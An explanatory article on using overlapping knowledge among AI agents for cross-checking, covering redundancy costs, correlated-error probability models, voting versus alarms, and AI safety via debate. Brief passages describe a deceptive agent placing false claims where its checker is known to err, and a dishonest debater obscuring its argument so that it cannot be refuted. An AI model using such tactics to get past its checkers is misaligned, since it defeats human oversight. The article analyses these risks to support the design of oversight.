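# Overlapping knowledge among AI agents as a means of cross-checking and oversight

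## What overlapping knowledge is and why designers remove it

A team of AI agents has overlapping knowledge, or knowledge redundancy, when two or more of them have the evidence or skill needed to judge the same claim. The opposite is specialisation, which divides knowledge or tasks so that each part belongs to one agent. Overlap costs money because several agents process the same material, so engineers have put much work into removing it. But overlap also matters for oversight, because an agent can judge another's claim only if it shares some of the relevant evidence or skill, or if the claim comes with a proof.

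### Agents and teams

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that observes and acts on an environment, often to reach a specified goal. The agents discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Software around the model turns its outputs into actions, feeds back the results and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

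A team is several such agents working on one job. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how teams work in Claude Code, a programming tool. A lead agent splits up the work, and its teammates claim tasks from a shared list and message each other. Each teammate has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. All of them load the same project files, but they don't receive the lead's conversation, and they don't see what another teammate reads later unless it sends a message. If every teammate runs on the same model, their skills therefore overlap nearly completely at the start, but they share very little evidence.

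In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) measure specialisation by comparing how often each agent performs each kind of action, on a scale from 0 (every agent does the same mix) to 1 (no action in common). They argue that specialists do better than generalists where bottlenecks stop agents from doing the whole job in parallel, and they tested this on pairs of agents making soup in a simulated kitchen. They judge performance by speed, and neither agent has to check whether the other made the soup correctly.

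### Four piles of documents

Suppose a company wants to buy another and has four agents review the target's contracts, accounts, source code and regulatory filings. Together they produce 1,000 claims, such as "the largest customer may cancel if ownership changes". In the divided design, each agent reads one type of material. In the overlapping design, each agent reads two types (contracts and accounts, accounts and code, code and filings, or filings and contracts), so two agents read each type.

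In the divided design, every claim rests on a sole holder, the only agent with the evidence for something the team relies on. If the contracts agent misreads the cancellation clause, the other three may notice contradictions in its report, but they can't tell that it misread the clause. In the overlapping design, each claim has a producer, the agent that made it, and a possible checker, an agent in a position to judge it. One agent also has both the contract and the accounts, so it can see that the customer who may cancel brings in a third of the revenue.

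Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model processes. If each pile is 200,000 tokens, the divided team reads 800,000 tokens in total and the overlapping team reads 1.6 million, so overlap doubles the cost of reading. Each agent in the overlapping team also has to process 400,000 tokens instead of 200,000.

### What a second agent can duplicate

Assigning two agents to the same contracts can mean duplicating computation, evidence, competence or the authority to object.

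Duplicated computation means doing the same work again on the same input, which catches slips. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) examines agents that plan from one another's reports. It notes that a reviewer of those reports can correct a calculation or find an assignment that the planner overlooked. Only a return to the source can reveal a resource that the reports left out. Similarly, a second agent that rereads the contracts agent's summary can fix the sums but can't see the clause that the summary left out.

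A reviewer needs duplicated evidence to catch some faults. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course page on reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a program), gives the example of a status panel in an insurer's customer portal. The panel fetches its data every time it appears on screen. The changed lines don't show that this is a mistake, but the project's plan requires the panel to store the data because an older system behind it can handle only 50 requests a second. The reviewing agent finds the fault because it has also read the plan.

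Competence is the ability to interpret the evidence. An agent may have access to a contract and still not know how courts read one of its clauses, and a job title in its instructions does not give it that knowledge. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) distinguishes dividing roles within one model from using different models, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that role names do not make a system dependable.

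An agent may have all of this and still lack the authority to object. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a paid service, several agents examine a pull request and grade their findings by severity, but their check always ends with a neutral result and never blocks the change. A company that wants a serious finding to stop a merge has to write that rule itself. Anthropic's course page deliberately leaves approval to people. The buyer in the example also has to decide whether the second reader of the contracts can hold a claim back from the final report or only attach a note that the lead agent is free to drop.

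Real designs mix these. For code review with a Claude Code team, Anthropic suggests assigning one teammate to security, one to performance and one to test coverage "so they don't overlap". But all three read the same pull request, so their evidence overlaps, and presumably their competence does too. If the security reviewer misses a flaw, the other two have read the same code and are probably able to recognize the flaw, but they haven't been told to look for it.

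### Spares and checkers

Engineers also duplicate parts so that one can take over when another fails. This guards against a danger Mieczkowski and colleagues mention, that a team of specialists may stall when a key member is unavailable. A perfect copy is the ideal spare because it behaves exactly as the original would have. But it is useless as a checker, which must answer differently from the producer when the producer is wrong. Agreement protocols, the procedures by which copies of a program settle on one result, don't solve this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says they "make replicas agree but not correct". In the overlapping design, the second reader of the contracts is a good spare whatever its faults, but it is a useful checker only if it would not misread the same clause as the first.

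### How overlap catches errors

The simplest method is voting, in which several agents answer the same question and the team takes the majority's answer. Reid and colleagues note that this can correct the errors of individuals. Voting needs at least three agents, because two who disagree would tie. The overlapping design as it stands has only two readers, so it cannot use this method.

Two readers are enough to flag a possible error. When they disagree about a claim, the team passes it to a third agent or a person, so only disputed claims get further reading. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) studies a graded form of this method and examines when checking the cases with close votes is better than checking the same number at random. The paper also points out that agents that inherit the same wrong source may all repeat its error.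 The vote can then have a wide margin, and a rule that checks only close votes would miss the error.

The remaining method is for one agent to judge another's claim, or for two agents to argue opposing answers before a judge, which is known as debate. The judging step in Anthropic's review service tests each reported bug against the code's actual behaviour. This removes false alarms but cannot catch bugs that no reviewer reported. For faults with an unclear cause, Anthropic suggests having five agents with rival theories try to disprove one another's. Judging requires more shared knowledge than voting, in which agents don't need to understand each other's reasons. A judge that cannot follow the evidence has little to go on except how convincing an argument sounds.

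### The case for removing overlap

Designers who remove overlap are concerned first with the cost of tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. It links the rise to agents and their repeated loops of reasoning, tool use and correction. Using several agents together multiplies the cost. According to Anthropic's figures from a research system built on the now superseded Claude Opus 4, quoted by software developer Simon Willison, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many.

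Growth in token use explains much of this. If n agents each receive the full shared context of L tokens, they read n × L tokens in total. When every agent's output is added to that context, L grows with n, so the total grows with the square of n. Dubey (2026), in *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination*, makes this argument and reports that five-agent code-review pipelines in operation use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run. Of these, 29–38%, or about 12,000 to 27,000 tokens, are redundant context, read by agents that do not act on it. These figures need caution because Dubey identifies neither the pipelines nor the counting method, and the paper has an arithmetic error elsewhere (it bounds the chance of an agent starting too early at 0.003, but its own formula and inputs give 0.203). The definition of redundancy is also doubtful, since it would presumably include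 context read by an agent that checked a file, found nothing wrong and said nothing.

Still, checking seems to be expensive. *Tokenomics* (2026) traced token use in ChatDev, a system in which agents develop software together, and found it heavily concentrated in the code-review stage, where agents pass the full code back and forth. A review by Anthropic's service costs $15–25 on average and takes about 20 minutes.

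Another complaint about overlapping knowledge is delay. Dubey's method activates each agent only when its turn comes and gives the idle ones a short summary. In the paper's tests, this cut the average time per task from 38.4 to 29.7 seconds.

Overlap also takes up tokens that agents could use for reasoning. *PACE* (2026) calculates how many tokens remain for each call when a team works under a fixed budget. It subtracts every agent's overhead (instructions, role descriptions, repeated message histories) and divides the rest by the number of agents times the number of rounds. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and an overhead of 5,000 per agent, a single agent has 95,000 tokens left for reasoning, while four agents talking for three rounds have about 6,700 per call. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may lose track of earlier instructions as the context window fills. *OpenCodeReview* (2026)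 gives every file a separate context for this reason. It also saves tokens in other ways, and reports using 5 to 15 times fewer than Claude Code while producing more accurate reviews.

Duplicated retrieval is the complaint most relevant to shared knowledge, and D3MAS (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), a framework for coordinating agents, was designed to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues measured three kinds of redundancy in teams of four to eight agents answering questions from two standard test sets. Memory redundancy is the percentage of knowledge items that more than one agent retrieves, task redundancy is the percentage of sub-task assignments that overlap, and reasoning redundancy covers inference steps that are very similar in meaning. They report that knowledge duplication in agents' communications averaged 47.3%. D3MAS shows agents who is handling each sub-problem, assigns most items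 of knowledge to one agent, and has agents read each other's conclusions instead of working them out again. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut redundancy by 46% on average and that accuracy rose.

Other methods of pruning, which means removing agents or messages to save cost, reduce token use by up to 94.5%, according to *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025). These reductions do not always lower the customer's bill. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that papers on pruning usually count the tokens passed between agents, while providers charge for everything in each agent's prompt, so a method that cuts links but lengthens the remaining prompts can raise the bill.

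### Shared knowledge, different errors

On D3MAS's measure of memory redundancy, the divided design for the company purchase scores 0% and the overlapping design scores 100%, the worst possible result. The measure doesn't distinguish between two agents that fetched the same contract by accident and two that a designer told to read it so that one could check the other. Zhang and colleagues want agents to share "minimal sufficient information", meaning enough to produce the answer, but judging another agent's answer can take more. An agent that builds on another's conclusion without repeating the inference skips work that might have exposed a mistake. D3MAS still keeps some duplication. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted part of the memory and made agents fail at random, it kept 80% accuracy while rival systems fell to 45%, a result they attribute to "redundant information pathways".

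Restoring the overlap does not automatically restore the check, because copies of one model tend to share errors, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes. Same-model redundancy, which uses several instances of one model, is the easiest kind to arrange and the most prone to shared errors. Diverse redundancy uses agents that differ in model, training, method or source of evidence. A checker needs enough shared knowledge to judge a claim and errors different enough to notice when the claim is wrong, and a designer who increases one may lose some of the other. For example, two instances of one model reading the same contract have everything they need to judge its cancellation clause, but they may misread it in the same way. An agent with different training and documents is less likely to repeat that misreading, but also less likely to recognize it as a mistake.

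## Probability models: what a second agent adds when errors are shared

A second reader of the contracts is worth adding only if it is often right where the first reader is wrong. In the 1980s, engineers studying programs written in several versions found a way to calculate how often this happens, and their mathematics also applies to AI agents. Suppose that each of the 1,000 claims about the target company answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the largest customer may cancel if ownership changes, and that every agent gets 10% of the claims wrong.

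### Independent errors

Errors are independent if one agent's mistake on a claim makes another agent's mistake on it neither more nor less likely. Two readers with independent errors are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of claims, or 10 of the 1,000. The first reader makes 100 errors, and the second disagrees with it on the 90 of those claims that the second gets right.

A majority of three is wrong if exactly two agents err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or if all three do, which adds 0.1%. The total is 2.8%, or 28 in 1,000 claims. A majority of five is wrong on 0.9% of claims and a majority of nine on 0.09%, and adding enough independent agents can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired. The error rate also depends on how the votes are counted. Kurni compares nine agents who vote together with a hierarchy in which three groups of three each report only their majority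 verdict. When each agent errs 10% of the time, Kurni's formulas give an error rate of 0.23% for the hierarchy, more than twice the 0.09% for the single vote, because a 2–1 verdict in one group counts the same as a unanimous verdict in another.

Engineers took the independence assumption from hardware, where separate parts usually wear out separately. Programs fail instead because of mistakes in their design, and different designers can make mistakes in the same places.

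### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even programmers who never communicate will produce programs that tend to fail together. They imagine the whole population of programmers who might write a program to some specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs fail on it, which later authors call the difficulty of x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. Since the variance of any quantity is its mean square minus its squared mean, this gives

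P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be the squared mean, and the variance is added to that. A variance can't be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

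For the company purchase, suppose that 900 of the claims rest on plain wording, on which agents err 3.7% of the time, and 100 rest on ambiguous wording, on which they err 67% of the time. The average error rate is still 10%, but two agents are now both wrong on about 46 claims instead of 10, and about 45 of those are ambiguous. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other program failed too. In this example, learning that the first agent was wrong raises the probability that the second was wrong from 10% to 46%.

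Small differences in difficulty can matter a great deal when programs are reliable. Eckhardt and Lee work through a case in which, on about 99% of inputs, no program fails, and on any other input at most 10% of programs fail. Each program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the varying difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. The difficulty distribution is hypothetical, since Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real ones, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) is among the recent works that find coding agents' programs failing together more often than expected by chance.

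Two instances of one language model fit this description closely. If the model samples randomly, θ(x) is the share of its runs that get claim x wrong, and two separate runs on x are each wrong independently with that probability. If the model gives the same answer every time, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, so both instances are wrong on the same 100 claims and the second reader exposes none of those errors.

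### Agents that find different things hard

The variance term assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each come from a different one, because the developers use different languages, tools or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

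P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose half of the claims concern American contracts and half concern German ones. Agent A errs on 2% of the American claims and 18% of the German ones, and agent B does the reverse. Each errs on 10% of claims overall. Both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of claims, or about 4 of the 1,000. Two agents of type A would both be wrong on about 16.

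Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, because estimating it takes many programs written by each method. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated it from two experiments and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the second experiment was rather contrived. Diversity can help even if the covariance isn't negative. The programs in a mixed pair never fail together more often than the average for an AA pair and a BB pair, and they fail together equally often only if each input is as hard for one method as for the other.

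The mixed pair isn't always the better choice. If B makes far more errors than A, an AB pair may fail together more often than an AA pair. Littlewood and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses beat any pair made from the two best methods.

### The common-shock model

Nobody can measure the difficulty of every claim before the agents read the contracts. A simpler model puts all the dependence into one number, rho. With probability rho, all the agents share a single outcome, right or wrong; otherwise their errors are independent. Rho is then exactly the correlation between two agents' errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses this model for several calls to one language model. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) had earlier built dependence into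 votes, for both juries and machines.

If rho is 0.4, an illustrative value, the two readers share one outcome on 400 of the 1,000 claims, and that outcome is wrong on 40. On the other 600 they err independently and are both wrong on 6. They are therefore both wrong on 46 claims, compared with 10 if all their errors were independent. The second reader exposes 54 of the first reader's 100 errors instead of 90.

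The two readers disagree 108 times, with the first wrong in 54 cases and the second wrong in the other 54. Independent readers would disagree 180 times. A manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the pair with shared errors, although both pairs are equally accurate and the shared errors hide 36 more of the first reader's mistakes.

The same reasoning gives the error rate for a majority of any odd number of agents. Where ε is the error rate of one agent and M(n) is the error rate of a majority of n independent agents,

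P(majority wrong) = rho × ε + (1 − rho) × M(n).

For three agents this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.028 = 5.7%, or 57 claims instead of 28. For nine it is about 41 claims. Adding agents shrinks M(n) towards zero but does not change rho × ε, so the majority is wrong on at least 40 claims however many agents vote. The first two extra agents remove 43 of the 60 errors that voting can remove, and any further agents can remove only the other 17.

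Three agents gain 43 claims, while independent agents would have gained 72. Redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected from independent agents that voting achieves, is therefore 0.6, and in this model it always equals 1 − rho. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured 0.43 for three AI-written programs, although they calculated it over whole sets of tests instead of single answers.

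Anchan and Sen treat a dedicated checker in much the same way. Their checker catches a proportion q of the producer's errors whose cause it doesn't share, and none of the rest. If q is 90% and the checker shares the cause of 40% of errors, it catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all errors, the same as the second reader.

### The same correlation can mean different things for a vote

Anchan and Sen warn that correlation alone does not determine the minimum error rate. The company purchase shows how far apart the answers can be. The example with 100 ambiguous claims also has a correlation of 0.4, and it also gives 46 joint errors. But it differs from the common-shock model in what happens when the agents face a hard claim. They don't copy one answer. They each become more likely to err, which is how Kurni's model represents shared failure. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers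 a third possibility, in which difficulty varies smoothly from claim to claim according to a beta distribution. With an error rate of 10%, the four patterns give these numbers of errors per 1,000 claims:

| Pattern of errors | Two readers both wrong | Majority of three wrong | Very large majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Common shock, correlation 0.4 | 46 | 57 | 40 |
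| Beta distribution, correlation 0.4 | 46 | 81 | 64 |
| 100 ambiguous claims, correlation 0.4 | 46 | 78 | 100 |

With the ambiguous claims, a very large team is no better than one agent and worse than three. Each agent is wrong on those claims 67% of the time, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in one of their examples, where reliability peaked at seven programs and then declined. They show that voting helps on average if no input causes more than half of the population to fail, but a low average error rate does not guarantee this.

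Anchan and Sen also derive the highest error rate that a majority vote among very many agents can have, given the agents' individual error rate and the correlation between their errors. With an individual error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, the highest is about 18% and the lowest is zero. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, 184 are hard, and agents get almost exactly half of their answers wrong on those and 1% wrong on the rest. A large enough vote gets all the hard claims right if the agents' error rate on them is slightly below 50%, and all of them wrong if it is slightly above.

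*Odds Law* (2026) summarizes the loss differently, as an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). With a correlation of 0.4, this number never exceeds 2.5, however many agents vote. The formula describes how much the split of the vote varies, so it can't give a team's error rate. The table shows that teams with the same effective number can differ widely in accuracy.

### Voting and raising an alarm

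The first column of the table is the same for all three correlated patterns because the error rate and the correlation fully determine how often two agents are wrong together. A pair of agents whose disagreements serve as an alarm is therefore easier to assess than a vote. One correct agent is enough to raise the alarm, which only has to show that something may be wrong, while a vote has to produce the right answer.

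If a person who is always right settles the 108 disagreements, only the 46 joint errors remain. If a third agent settles them, the result is the same as a majority vote of three agents, but the third agent reads only 108 claims instead of 1,000. In the common-shock model, it gets 11 wrong, which brings the total to 57. In the model with ambiguous claims, it gets 32 wrong, because 44 of the disagreements concern ambiguous wording that the third agent usually misreads too. So a better reader, or a person, may help more with disputed claims than another vote would.

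In the common-shock model, adding a third reader and flagging every claim on which the three don't all agree reduces undetected errors from 46 to 41 but raises disputes from 108 to 162. If the readers' errors were independent, undetected errors would fall from 10 to 1.

Eckhardt and Lee count a detected failure as a failure because they have flight control in mind, where no one may be able to take over in time. Littlewood and colleagues concentrate on a nuclear plant's protection system in which either of two programs can shut the reactor down, so a dangerous failure requires both to miss the same emergency. A team of agents that can refer a claim to a person is more like the protection system, as long as a false alarm does less harm than a missed error.

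Diversity also works better for alarms than for votes. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to spread different methods across systems in which one working program is enough, but no simple rule for systems that need two out of three. Littlewood and colleagues add that diverse methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse. For example, three agents might check three groups of 50 claims, with A wrong on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each agent is wrong on 100 claims, but the majority is wrong on all 150, because two of the three are wrong about each claim. If one agent's objection is enough to raise an alarm, the same three agents miss no errors, since one of them is always right.

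Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat voting and alarms as versions of one rule, under which a proposal passes if at least k of n agents approve it. The threshold k can range from a single approval to unanimity, with a majority vote in between. Requiring unanimity lets any agent block a proposal, as an alarm would, which stops more bad proposals but also more good ones. The more harmful a false approval is compared with a false rejection, the higher k should be. Shared errors weaken the protection of a unanimous rule because the agents may all approve the same bad proposal. If they share errors more on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote.

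Li and Hai also tested their model on votes from 28 language models, whose errors were strongly correlated. Compared with a simple majority, choosing k according to how serious each mistake was cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for the correlations cut it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from deciding which mistake was worse, which a designer can do without measuring any correlations.

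### Wrong answers that differ

Yes-or-no claims are the hardest to cross-check, because two agents who are both wrong must give the same answer. When more answers are possible, two agents who are both wrong can give different ones. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) bases its model on this distinction between agreeing and being correct.

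Suppose the agents report the date on which a contract expires, and there are five equally likely wrong dates. Two independent readers are both wrong on 10 claims, but they give the same wrong date on only 2, so the other 8 show up as disagreements. When both agents are wrong on 46 claims, the number that show up as disagreements depends on what the agents share. If both read an illegible scan and guess, they pick the same wrong date on about 9 claims, and the other 37 show up as disagreements. If both rely on the same outdated amendment, they give the same wrong date every time. In the common-shock model with copied answers, 41 of the 46 errors would go undetected.

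Having more than two possible outputs also helps voting. McAllister and colleagues give the example of eleven programs and three possible outputs. If five programs are correct and the other six split three and three, no answer has a majority, but the correct one has the most votes. They prove that when errors are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely, adding programs helps if each is right more often than one time in r, where r is the number of possible answers. With four possible answers, voting can in principle give a reliable result even if each program is right only 30% of the time. Much of this advantage disappears if one wrong answer is especially likely, because errors then concentrate on it as they would in a yes-or-no question.

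For the company purchase, this is a reason to ask agents for the notice period, the clause number and the sum at stake instead of just "yes, the customer may cancel". Two agents can reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons, and more detailed answers can reveal the difference.

### Messages, unequal competence and deception

All of these calculations assume that the agents answer separately. Suppose instead that the second reader sees the first reader's answer and adopts it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. In the common-shock example, the second reader then exposes only 27 errors instead of 54, and the joint errors rise from 46 to 73. Its own error rate stays at 10%, because it gives up as many wrong answers as right ones, so testing each agent's accuracy would not reveal the loss. Messages can also help, for instance when one agent points out a clause the other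 missed, but the models cannot represent an agent changing its answer for a good reason.

These models also mostly assume that the agents are equally competent. McAllister and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations with independent errors. In one example, five programs with four possible outputs had individual accuracies ranging from 36% to 82%. A strict majority vote was right 73.5% of the time, less often than the best program alone, while choosing the most common answer was right 85.1% of the time. If a weak second reader is used to flag errors and is independently wrong about 30% of claims, it catches 70 of the first reader's 100 errors but also flags 270 correct claims.

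The formulas for difficulty are averages over many possible programs or agents, so two particular agents may share all of their errors or none. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the only way to know is to measure the pair in use.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for the models, because they treat errors as accidents whose pattern does not depend on who is checking. An agent that wanted false claims to pass, and knew which 100 claims its checker would misjudge, could confine its false claims to those 100. The checker would still be right 90% of the time but would expose none of the false claims. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the agent would have made the covariance as large as possible, and a correlation measured on honest mistakes would not reveal this.

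## Theory: how much a checker must know

The formulas for shared errors assume that a second agent can judge the first agent's claim, but they don't specify how much it must know to do so. Information theory supplies one argument that giving two agents the same evidence has no benefit.

### Why shared evidence might add nothing

*PACE* proves this for an idealized team. Call the right answer Y and the context that every agent receives X. Each agent may also hold private evidence. Where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that Z gives about Y to someone who already has X, the result is

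if I(Y; private evidence | X) = 0, then I(Y; messages | X) = 0.

The proof takes one step. Agents can compose their messages only from X, their private evidence and chance, and processing evidence can't add information about the thing it is evidence for. So if two agents have read the same contract and nothing else relevant, discussing the cancellation clause can't produce any information that the contract lacked. An agent that has read the accounts might tell them something new. This argument implies that the buyer should give every agent different documents.

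But the result describes what an ideal reader could learn, one who draws every conclusion that X supports and so has no use for a checker. Real models misread clauses, and *PACE* points out that they can improve by spending more computation on the same evidence. In the common-shock example, the second reader exposes 54 of the first reader's 100 errors, although both have read the same contracts. This helps a manager who hasn't read the contract. The first reader's answer alone has a 10% risk of being wrong. That risk falls to about 5% if the second reader agrees and rises to 50% if it disagrees.

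In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other language models and asking them to find what is wrong with it. All the models see the same text. Idrissi does not treat their agreement as conclusive and notes that their errors are not independent, but finds that their objections often save time.

The result does not cover outside feedback either, such as running a program to see whether it works. It also does not show whether discussion beats an alternative that uses the same amount of compute, such as collecting more separate answers. *PACE* treats that question as one for experiment.

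Private evidence can also be useless unless a checker has all of it. *PACE* gives the example of three random bits, where the answer is whether their sum is odd. Any one or two of the bits reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. Similarly, a claim that a customer can cancel may depend on a clause, an amendment that suspends the clause, and a regulatory filing that shows whether the amendment took effect. A checker that has seen only two of the three may be no better able to judge the claim than one that has seen none.

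### Debaters with different knowledge

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) uses geometry to calculate how much two models with different knowledge can gain by debating. Each possible answer is a point in a space with many dimensions. Each model can reach only part of the space, and that part represents what it knows. An arrow of length 1 represents the judge's preferences, and an answer scores higher the further it reaches in the arrow's direction. The best score a model can achieve is the length of the arrow's projection onto the model's part of the space.

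K is the better of the two models' best scores. The other model may cover directions that this one lacks, and the private information value, η (eta), is the length of the arrow's shadow on those extra directions. They lie at right angles to everything the first model covers, so by Pythagoras's theorem the two models together can score √(K² + η²). The advantage of debate is therefore

advantage = √(K² + η²) − K.

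If K is 0.8, an η of 0.1 gives an advantage of about 0.006, and an η of 0.5 gives about 0.14. Five times as much private information gives 23 times the advantage, because for small η the advantage is roughly η²/(2K). With K at 0.8, η can't exceed 0.6, since the arrow has length 1, so debate can add at most 0.2. Two models that cover exactly the same part of the space gain nothing, because the advantage comes entirely from knowledge that one of them lacks.

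The same formula gives the gain from each further debater, with K replaced by the team's current score. Suppose a team starts at 0.8 and each new debater brings private information of 0.3 that no earlier debater had. The first adds 0.054, the second 0.051, the third 0.048 and the fourth 0.046, and a fifth would add nothing. Young's rule is to stop adding debaters when the next would cost more than it adds. If each costs the equivalent of 0.05, the team should add two.

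The rivalry that leads debaters to expose each other's errors can also stop them from pooling what they know, which destroys the advantage of debate. In this part of Young's model, each debater either contributes its private knowledge to a joint answer or argues for its own position, and arguing earns it a bonus, λ. The joint answer scores R if both contribute and P, a lower score, if both argue. If only one contributes, the score is lower still. A second debater that sees the first one argue will argue too. The first debater therefore compares R with P + λ and contributes only if λ is below R − P. Above that threshold both argue, even if the second would have been willing to contribute. If P is the single-model score of 0.8, the threshold equals the advantage of debate, which is 0.14 when η is 0.5 and 0.006 when η is 0.1.

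These numbers depend on linear scoring, where an answer's score is how far it reaches along one arrow. Young acknowledges that real standards contain thresholds and conditions. A report on the purchase might be worthless unless it combines the contracts with the accounts. Young constructs a similar case in which each model scores zero alone but the two together get a nonzero score.

The formula can give the maximum advantage even when two models are nearly alike. Suppose each model covers a single line in a plane, the two lines are one degree apart, and K is 0.8. Any two different lines span the whole plane, so η is 0.6 and the advantage is 0.2, the same as for lines at right angles. To reach that answer, the debaters would have to subtract one model's knowledge from the other's and magnify the difference 57 times. Young's conclusion that the advantage fades as models become more alike also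 requires assuming that the arrow lies equally close to the matching directions in both models.

Young also assumes that the debaters play optimally and that the judge can correctly score whatever they produce, and so describes the advantage as a ceiling. For a team of agents, the assumption about the judge is the bigger problem, because a lead agent that has read neither the contracts nor the accounts would have to score a conclusion that draws on both. The debaters in Young's model can do without shared knowledge partly because the judge has everything needed to evaluate them.

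Above all, the formula measures gains from new knowledge, not errors caught. K is the best score that a model's knowledge allows, whether or not the model achieves it. Suppose a contracts agent could have scored 0.8 but misread a clause and scored 0.6. A copy that read the clause correctly could recover the 0.2, but Young's formula values that copy at zero because it adds no new knowledge.

### What an opponent must be able to find

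In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers they could not have worked out alone. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose the target company has 1,024 contracts, and the contracts agent reports that 60 of them let the other party cancel if ownership changes. If an opponent disputes the number, the contracts agent must state how many of the 60 are among the first 512 contracts and how many are among the rest. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to one that is. The contracts agent then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds one contract remains, and the judge reads it. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers, where the judge only has to add up the counts and test one number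 at the end.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks a proposed solution directly can handle the class of problems called NP. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and is thought to be far larger. They call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

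The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single faulty step. The judge reads the location of that step, then checks the step against its inputs. For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps.

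All of this reduces what the judge needs to know, but not what the opponent does. In the contract example, the judge reads one contract, while the opponent must recognize in every round which half contains the miscount and may have to read all 1,024 contracts. Debate moves the need for overlapping knowledge from the judge to the opponent. Irving and colleagues say the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same model for both, which Young points out would reduce the advantage in the geometric model to zero. Irving and colleagues also note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Likewise, if the contracts agent is the only one with access to the contracts and can misquote them, its opponent has no evidence to show the judge.

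Access to the contracts may not be enough either. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent knows one is false but can't find which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it had already arisen in practical trials. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had offered a remedy that lets an honest debater with limited computing power beat a liar with unlimited power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge.

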